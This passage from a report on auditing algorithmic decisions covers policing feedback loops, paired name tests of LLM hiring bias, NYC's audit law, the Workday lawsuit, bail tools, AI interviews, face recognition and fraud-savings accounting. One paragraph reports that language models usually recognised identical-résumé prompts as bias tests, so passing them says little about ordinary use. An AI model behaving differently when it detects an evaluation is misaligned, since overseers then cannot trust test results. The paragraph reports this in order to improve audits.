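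A field trial in Los Angeles provides evidence on the other side. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested between days when officers followed the algorithm's map and days when they followed a human analyst's. Two of the researchers had helped to found PredPol, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly strong. However, it shows only that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, who may have relied on the same skewed records. Because the maps switched from day to day, the trial also could not detect a feedback loop that builds up over years. Feedback is therefore a plausible risk, and a serious one for offences that police discover themselves, but its size in real policing is unknown.

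Removing a suspicious input does not break a feedback loop. Van Schie and colleagues note that the Dutch police removed the share of residents with a non-Western migration background as an input to their crime forecasting system before using it nationwide in 2017, but that the system still learned from past reports. One fix is to send some patrols to randomly chosen places and train the model on what they find. Another is to give less weight to crimes that police discover in heavily patrolled areas.

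Tax audits may also create a feedback loop. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) explains that the IRS counts an audit as having found an error if the taxpayer does not reply, and uses past results to plan new audits. IRS officials found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. The agency may therefore keep choosing people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax. It planned to start excluding these cases from its results in June 2025, which is a simple and sensible fix. The random audits that the researchers used could be used to check whether this works.

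### From symptom to repair

An auditor can use the following table to choose the next test. A system may have several of these problems at once, so the auditor should measure the gap again after each repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otherwise identical people get different scores | The model uses the trait directly | Change only that trait for everyone and compare the scores | Remove the input, retrain and look for proxies |
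| Groups score differently, but changing the trait has little effect | Proxies | Change related inputs together; check which inputs vary with the trait | Remove the proxy or replace it with a more relevant input |
| One group breaks the rules more often in the training data than in random checks | Staff chose past cases in different ways | Compare the groups using only randomly chosen cases | Train on random cases, or reweight the others |
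| People with the same score differ in what the programme is meant to address | The wrong target | Compare the groups on a second measure, such as illness instead of cost | Change the target |
| The gap is larger than perfect knowledge of the same target would produce | Prediction errors or missing data | Simulate the selection on randomly checked cases | Fill in the missing records or find better inputs |
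| Records increase wherever staff are sent to look | Feedback | Check some places or people at random | Learn from random checks and independent reports |

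## Testing a system from outside: hiring software

Outsiders can test hiring software without a copy of it by sending in applications that differ in one detail and comparing the answers. This is a version of the test that reporters ran on Rotterdam's welfare model, where they had a copy and changed one trait at a time. Rejected job applicants don't have that access, and may not know whether the employer used software to screen them.

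### How a paired test works

Economists developed the method to test human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than identical ones with Black-sounding names. A test of software follows the same steps:

1. Collect job adverts and write an application that suits each one.
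2. Copy each application and change one signal, usually the name. Researchers take names from lists that they have already checked for how strongly people associate them with a race or sex.
3. Submit the two versions separately and in random order, so that neither affects the answer to the other.
4. Record each answer by a rule fixed in advance, such as "invited to a phone interview or not".
5. Count the pairs in which the two versions got different answers.

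In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models in this way. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs, told each model to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to call the candidate.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore

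(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would divide about evenly. A division as uneven as 953 to 443 would almost never happen by chance.

### How many pairs a test needs

The number depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect and on how often the two versions get different answers. If *q* is the share of pairs that split and *g* is the gap, the test needs roughly

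*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *q* / *g*²

pairs. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for significance, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. For a model that splits 5.8% of pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes

7.84 × 0.058 / 0.01² ≈ 4,550 pairs

or 9,100 applications. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, split 15.2% of pairs and would need many more.

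| Gap to detect, in percentage points | Pairs needed if 5.8% split | Pairs needed if 15.2% split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 505 | 1,320 |
| 2 | 1,140 | 2,980 |
| 1 | 4,550 | 11,900 |
| 0.5 | 18,200 | 47,700 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. Matching still greatly reduces the number of applications needed. Without it, detecting a one-point gap when the callback rate is near 50% would take about 39,000 applications in each of the two groups. An auditor who writes several pairs for the same advert needs somewhat more pairs, because those pairs are not fully independent.

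These numbers are easy to reach with a language model that anyone can pay to use, but hard to reach with a single employer. In the largest recent test of American employers, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big firms, or about 385 pairs per firm, and found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names. If 15% of pairs split, a test with 385 pairs can reliably detect only a gap of 5.5 points or more. Sending one employer thousands of fake applications would also waste its recruiters' time.

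### What tests of recent models found

Gao and colleagues found that only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. The largest gap was 3.01 percentage points, in Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues also tested 12 of the later models for differences by sex, and ten favoured women. The table shows which names got more callbacks in six of the models, and by how many percentage points.

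| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Black, 0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The smallest gaps, 0.37 and 0.18, could be due to chance, since the researchers tested so many models. The researchers suggest that developers' later training pushed models away from the bias in their original data, at first too far and then closer to neutral. That is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) lists older examples that point the same way, from an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's" to a 2024 study of résumé screening by Wilson and Caliskan.

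In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no reliable gap between groups. They put 40 different names on 12 job applications, and did the same with loan files and emergency patients. They asked each model to rate one candidate from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, chance alone would produce about two significant results. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point scale, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

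Other results differ. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one of three industries. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) mentions an audit of 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women.

In the newest tests, most gaps are small and several favor Black or female names, so together the tests give little support to the common fear that current models mark those names down. A man who loses an interview because of his name still has a fair complaint, and Gao and colleagues say that bias in either direction violates the requirement of equal treatment.

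### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because researchers tested different models, and vendors replace their models often. But results conflict even for GPT-3.5. It favoured men in the test by Gao and colleagues, while the study of three industries found it biased in all of them, apparently against men. The wording of the job adverts may also matter. In another study that *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites, adverts in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT reproduced the same slant when judging candidates.

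A test's ability to detect discrimination also depends on whether the model gives a yes-or-no answer or a score. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), most models shortlisted every candidate, so a yes-or-no test could not have found a gap. Scores from 0 to 100 showed a common difference of less than 0.13 points between minority and Anglo candidates. A difference that small is usually harmless when an employer invites everyone who scores above 70. But if two equally good candidates score 80.0 and 80.1 and the employer interviews only one, the tenth of a point always determines who gets the interview.

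Some tests make the model rank identical candidates without allowing ties, so the order of the list may affect the ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate listed gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or sex. When they allowed ties, the models tied identical applications every time. By contrast, Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models did not reliably abstain from choosing between equally qualified candidates.

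Identical résumés under four different names also look like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what such a request was for, 89% of the answers called it a check for fairness or bias, but only 2% did when they hid the comparison by adding candidates of different quality. Passing the obvious version therefore shows rather little about how a model behaves in ordinary use.

Auditors can also make mistakes. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for part of the sample, and the scores for Black names seemed to drop by 0.32 points. But the two groups of names were on different applications, and on the same applications the difference was 0.01. An auditor can guard against such errors by planting a known gap in the data and checking that the method finds it.

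### What a paired test misses

As in Rotterdam, a test that changes only one trait misses proxies, such as work histories, colleges and career breaks, which differ between real groups of applicants. Software that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment would treat Emily and Lakisha identically and still turn away many mothers. Deleting names does not solve this. *Beyond the Name* shows that models could often infer a candidate's background from the remaining text, although this had no detectable effect on the scores.

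Most tests also examine one trait at a time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an audit of models' advice in which Black women did worst across 42 prompt templates. An auditor needs about four times as many pairs to detect a difference between women's and men's race gaps as to detect a race gap of the same size. Adding age or disability raises the number again, and names indicate little about either.

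Testing a language model also differs from testing a product built on it, because the employer writes the advert, sets any minimum requirements and chooses which features to switch on. A small difference in scores may not matter if a recruiter then reads all 200 applications, but it could keep someone from getting the job if the recruiter reads only the top 20.

Name tests don't measure whether software picks the better-qualified candidate, so software that chose candidates at random would pass every one. Castleman found that many models could not consistently choose the better-qualified candidate's résumé, which is a serious fault even if it affects all groups equally.

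### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, makes some employers publish evidence about real applicants. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 180 of 600 white applicants (30%) and 48 of 200 Black applicants (24%), the impact ratio for Black applicants is 24 / 30, or 0.80. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires these figures for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, so it covers Black women as a group, unlike many academic tests.

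Unlike a paired test, the impact ratio compares real applicants who differ in many ways, so it cannot show whether a low ratio comes from the software or from differences in qualifications. An audit may also pool several employers' data. If one employer's tool favours men and another's favours women, the pooled ratio could be close to 1. The law sets no pass mark, and it does not require figures for age or disability.

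In 2024 a team led by Lucas Wright reported that a check of 391 employers had found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer whose recruiters make the final decision can often conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything.

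The city has done little to check compliance. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, which could add up quickly if imposed. But the state comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce the law, since applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them.

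### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can in principle force a company to hand over information that a voluntary audit leaves out. The best-known American case is against Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Some buy its recruitment product, Workday Recruiting.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, adds that his résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which his lawyers argue could have revealed his race.

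#### Whether a supplier can be liable

Workday's main defence is that employers make the decisions. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency", as the law firm Proskauer explains. He then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the judge accepted this as a possible basis for liability, since employers had allegedly handed Workday part of the job of rejecting applicants. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers would "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted in Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*). She rejected the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate, which left a claim of disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination.

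In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes a feature, Candidate Skills Match, that compares an application with the job advert and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The group covers people aged 40 or over who applied since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. It excludes people whom the software sorted only by criteria the employer had chosen, because Workday would then be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet.

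Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, so the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". More than 15,000 people joined the group.

A month before that ruling, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The federal employment regulator had supported Mobley's arguments in 2024. Private suits matter more now that the government is withdrawing from such cases. In March 2026, the judge confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to HR Dive.

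#### The fight over evidence

The case has so far produced little public evidence about how the software treats applicants. The plaintiffs caused part of the delay. In an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), the judge noted that their lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any of them by January.

The plaintiffs then failed to get the most useful documents. Workday tells customers that it tests its tools for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it could keep the results secret because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records of applicants, since Workday has no right to demand them. Some of those employers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. In *California Federal Court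 Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to have lawyers direct bias tests so that the results can stay private. This is sound legal advice, but it makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the tests found.

In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state, but she struck out a new argument that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

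#### Where the case stands

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of all affected applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It says applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from almost 500 that had not. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. In 2025 the judge had suggested graduation years as a substitute for age.

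Workday's comparison of employers is reasonable, but it would not reveal a moderate effect, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that applicants submitted 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and received 27 million offers, or one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with average chances would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row, but someone with a 2% chance at each job would have a 13% chance. Mobley's rejections are therefore a good reason to investigate but weak proof of discrimination. Comparing the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications for the same jobs would provide stronger proof.

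The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools put any group at a disadvantage.

### Test accounts, donated data and public records

Researchers can also create accounts on a job site that differ only in sex or age and record which adverts each account sees. This can reveal bias before anyone applies, though the site may detect and close the accounts.

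Real applicants can donate their data instead. European data protection law lets people ask a company for the information it holds about them, as the Uber drivers did, and a union or charity can pool the answers. Donated records show how a system treated applicants under an employer's actual settings. But people who feel wronged are the most likely to donate, so the records can't show how common their experience is among all applicants.

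Freedom of information laws apply only to public bodies, but these are large employers and often buy the same software as private firms. A request for the contract, the settings and any bias test costs little. If the agency refuses, the body that supervises it may release the information. Lighthouse Reports obtained the Swedish benefit data this way.

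## Comparing the system with the decisions it replaces

If an institution rejects a flawed automated system, people still have to decide who gets bail, a job or a benefit check, and they make mistakes too. Defenders of automated systems therefore argue that the fair comparison is with human officials. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes American criminal justice as "inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions, and disparate in its impacts". Different judges treat similar defendants differently, and the same judge may treat similar cases differently from day to day. Few courts or benefits offices count these mistakes, so staff can look better than software just because nobody has measured their errors. Critics who cite the 45% false positive rate of COMPAS for Black defendants should also ask what the rate would be for judges working without it.

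This is a strong argument, but whether the software does better has to be tested in each case. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) separates three questions: how well the software predicts, whether it predicts better than people, and whether people decide better once they have its predictions. Software may predict well but no better than people do, and even if it predicts better, people may not make better decisions with it.

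### The bail study

The best-known evidence that software can outperform officials is a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They estimated that a model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. The model could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

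The main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. They might have behaved differently from released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have noticed something that the records leave out. The researchers relied on the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random and that some judges were more lenient than others.

Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 and treat the 100 with the model's highest risk scores as jailed. If 45 of those 100 missed court, then 90 of the remaining 800 did too. That is about 20% fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail. The researchers know these outcomes because the lenient judge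 released all 900 and the court recorded whether they appeared.

The method cannot cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The researchers repeated the calculation for these defendants under several assumptions about what the judges had seen.

Judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of risk instead of choosing the riskiest. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual reasoning more consistently.

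These results come from simulations, and no court used the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a reanalysis of the same data by Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing the judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved outcomes. Whether replacing all their decisions was better depended on how a policymaker weighed jailing against crime.

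### What judges did with real scores

Two trials randomised whether the judge saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares reported by Ben-Michael and colleagues for Wisconsin and in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) for Utah.

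| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Four counties in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Tool recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judges ordered it without seeing the tool's output | 75% | 18% |
| Judges ordered it after seeing the output | 74% | 24% |

The tool's recommendations were harsher than judges' decisions in Wisconsin and far more lenient than those in Utah, so a comparison from one court may not hold in another. In Wisconsin, the tool did not measurably improve judges' decisions, and following its recommendations every time would have produced more false positives. In Utah, it made judges somewhat more lenient. Imai and colleagues show that whether this counts as an improvement depends on how heavily people weigh the harms of cash bail and of new crime. In general, the more heavily they weigh the harms of bail, the better the tool looks.

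They also point out that a risk score estimates what someone will do if released, not whether bail would prevent it. Bail may stop one high-risk defendant from offending, make no difference to another and make a third more likely to offend.

Other studies also suggest that scores change decisions without clearly improving the results. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to the scores, but it detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper noted that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

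Results were more favourable in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which released more people after adopting the Public Safety Assessment, without any increase in missed court dates or new crime. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the tool's development, reports this in *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*, based on a study of more than 60,000 people. The county also changed other policies, so the tool may account for only part of the result.

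### Field trials of AI interviews

The evidence from hiring is more encouraging. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed each interview and made the hiring decision. The main comparison, between applicants assigned to a human and those assigned to the AI, covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

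Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by humans. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. In a survey, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by humans.

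The retention figures matter more than the offer figures, because recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and might have judged those applicants more generously. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI interviews. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study. The trial supports using AI to conduct structured interviews for entry-level jobs, but it did not test letting AI decide whom to hire.

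In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI interviewer's report helps recruiters choose applicants. Of 4,323 applicants for technical jobs, 1,108 completed the interview. Among finalists chosen by recruiters who saw the report, 46% passed a later human interview, compared with 29% of those chosen by recruiters who saw only résumés and résumé scores. The later interviewer did not know which group a finalist came from. The estimated gap of 17 percentage points is imprecise, and the true gap could be from about 1 to 34 points. A second trial, with 34,493 applicants, found a similar gap that was not statistically significant. Two of the four researchers work for the company that sells the interviews.

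About three-quarters of the people invited to these interviews never completed them. A firm may not mind, but the burden of screening has moved to the applicants.

The effect on different groups can also depend on the stage of hiring. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for American technology jobs to recorded interviews, live online interviews or no interview. Recorded interviews, in which people answer questions with no interviewer present, cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with a cut of 17 points for live ones. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

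However, an AI tool that scored the completed interviews rated women and underrepresented minorities higher than human recruiters did. Shortlists based on its scores contained over 10 percentage points more women. Its scores also predicted applicants' career success a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. An employer that compared only the two sets of scores would see the gain for women but miss the women who dropped out before completing the interview.

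### When staff and software burden different groups

Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently applicants with only Dutch nationality more often than those with another nationality. The first version of Smart Check had the opposite biases. Replacing the caseworkers with it would therefore have shifted the burden of wrongful investigations from some groups to others. An average error rate for all applicants would not show this shift.

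In the later pilot, the reweighted model's biases resembled the caseworkers'. The city could not tell whether caseworkers would have done better or worse with the same applications, because the model screened all of them. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers instead would have let the city compare the two.

### Did the Croydon cameras reduce crime?

A system can also outperform staff at its task without achieving its purpose. The Metropolitan Police report 173 arrests from 24 operations during the six-month trial of fixed face recognition cameras in Croydon. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls by 21%. The Home Office repeated these figures in November 2026 when it announced new laws on the technology. An article in The Spectator Australia attributes the fall to deterrence.

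That is possible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish it, for several reasons:

- Crime may have fallen in similar places without cameras. Suppose Croydon went from 2,000 offences to 1,790, a fall of 10.5%, while comparable town centres saw a fall of 8%. Croydon would have had about 1,840 offences anyway, so the cameras could account for only about 50 fewer.
- The force chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. A place chosen after an unusually bad year will often improve without any help.
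- Officers were present whenever the cameras were on, and their presence may have deterred offenders.
- Some offenders may have moved to streets outside the area that the force measured.

The force says it made an arrest every 35 minutes, which implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or 2% of the six months. Any deterrent effect would therefore have to last well beyond each operation. It might, since the cameras stay up and passers-by may not know when they are on. The fall also varied with the period measured. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* gives an earlier figure of 12%, after 103 arrests.

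The arrests are better evidence of a benefit. One was of a woman wanted since 2004, whom the police would probably not have found that day without the cameras. The force could estimate how many arrests the cameras added by running some operations with the same officers but the cameras off.

One way to measure the effect of cameras on crime is to list 20 suitable hotspots, install cameras at ten chosen at random, and compare the two groups. Even without random choice, a comparison area would still help. In *Do Military Deployments Reduce Crime?*, Gonzalez (2026) studied the National Guard's deployment in Washington in August 2025. He compared the change in crime in areas with troops to the change in areas without them, then checked how the same areas had differed at that time of year in the past. This removes the effects of city-wide trends and ordinary seasonal differences between areas.

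*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) is a controlled study of 268 cities that adopted face recognition at different times between 1997 and 2020. Homicide and serious violence fell in cities that adopted it, and racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not increase. The result is promising, but cities that bought the software early may also have improved their policing in other ways. American police have mostly used face recognition to identify suspects after a crime, so the study provides little evidence about live cameras. Police trials of live cameras in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice had not produced clear evidence of operational benefits, according to a comparison described by Computer Weekly.

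### Calculating the savings from fraud scoring

When an operator claims that a fraud model "saved £1.8 million", the figure often includes only the payments that staff stopped. A proper calculation subtracts the costs, including the harm to innocent people, and is repeated for an alternative to the model. In each column of the invented example below, staff check 10,000 claims at £40 each, and each wrongful payment is worth £600. Of the claims the model flags, 30% would lead to a wrongful payment, compared with 10% of claims chosen at random.

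| | Model | Random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payments stopped | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Headline saving | £1,800,000 | £600,000 |
| Money the office would have recovered anyway (25%) | −£450,000 | −£150,000 |
| Staff time | −£400,000 | −£400,000 |
| Software | −£300,000 | £0 |
| Harm to honest claimants, at £20 each | −£140,000 | −£180,000 |
| Net benefit | £510,000 | −£130,000 |

The model is worth £510,000 compared with no checks and £640,000 compared with random ones. Both are far below the headline figure. If checks also deter fraud, the operator should add an estimate of that benefit to both columns.

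The least certain number is the £20 for average harm, which might be reasonable for a day's delay and an hour spent finding documents. If the office suspends payments for weeks, the average could easily be £100. The model would then have a net cost of £50,000, although it would still be better than random checks. An operator should publish the result for several values of average harm, and should look at the worst cases separately because a few people could lose their homes even if the average is low.

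Ignoring harm can be expensive for the government too, as Australia's refunds and compensation for Robodebt showed.

### What error rates leave out

Software may make fewer mistakes per decision than staff and still harm more people, because it can check cases that officials would not have had time to review. If officials review 20,000 cases a year and 20% end in a false accusation, 4,000 people are falsely accused. If software reviews a million cases a year and only 5% end in a false accusation, 50,000 people are.

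A program can also repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. If a shared tenant score misjudges seasonal work, for example, applying at another office that uses the score does not help. The result can be harder to contest when the operator keeps the model's inputs secret, although officials do not always give their true reasons either.

Software has advantages over caseworkers when the operator is willing to look for errors. Reporters could change the sex on every record in Rotterdam's data and measure the effect on the scores, which nobody could do with a caseworker's past decisions. An operator that finds a fault can also correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining hundreds of staff is slow and may not work. The correction needs testing too, as Amsterdam's experience shows.

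### Which alternatives to compare

The existing process is only one possible comparison. An operator should consider at least four others before it buys a model.

| Alternative | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| No targeting: the office pays claims without singling anyone out for a check | Whether the checks are worth having at all |
| Random checks | Whether the model finds more than chance, and at what cost to the groups it flags most |
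| A few simple rules | Whether a complex model adds enough to justify its cost and secrecy |
| Help with filling in forms | How many errors the office could prevent without accusing anyone |

Simple rules may do nearly as well as a complex model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, perhaps because criminal records contain only a few useful facts. Claimants' innocent errors cause about a fifth of British benefit overpayments by value. Help with forms might prevent some of these errors, though it will not stop a determined fraudster. An office could test this by offering a phone call to a random half of new claimants and comparing the errors in the two groups a few months later.

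When a flag leads to help, the operator can also test whether targeting the highest scorers is worthwhile. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in Johnson County, Kansas. A mental health team contacts people from high, medium and low risk groups without knowing which group each person is in, and the trial compares them with a randomly chosen control group. If contact helps medium-risk people more than high-risk people, the team should focus on the medium-risk group, even if the model predicts risk accurately.

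## What the law forbids and what it requires to be tested

The law can forbid the best-performing system available while allowing one that wrongly flags thousands of people. As of December 2026, the rules differ greatly between the European Union, Britain and the United States.

### Uses that the EU bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI. Most of these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Five of them matter most for scoring and surveillance.

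| Banned use | What remains legal |
|---|---|
| Social scoring: rating people over time on their behaviour or traits, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | Judging a loan application on the applicant's debts |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | Helping an officer assess someone already linked to a crime by verifiable facts |
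| Building a face database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | A watchlist made from selected photographs |
| Recognising emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and most uses elsewhere, under stricter rules |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Three exceptions, described below |

The EU's ban on crime prediction covers only some uses. Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* explains that police may not predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from their face or other personal characteristics, without objective facts about what the person did. A tool like COMPAS, which counts past arrests, would probably fall outside the ban. Software that forecasts crime by place probably would too, because it does not score individuals.

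Police may use live face recognition to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects and convicts. The last exception covers only listed crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must also allow such use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand.

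British police use face recognition much more broadly. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, they used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking their conditions, according to the Home Office. The EU's exceptions probably wouldn't allow police to search a crowd for people just to check that they were obeying their conditions. They also wouldn't cover a search for someone wanted for missing a court date over a minor theft.

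The bans have produced little visible enforcement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no regulator had announced action in the first year. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover became available in August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the enforcement rules start in August 2026. In May 2026 countries were still appointing their authorities. Denmark's regulator has since completed its first inspections, which included the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

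Older laws have achieved more so far. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of pictures of faces, €30.5 million under data protection law.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

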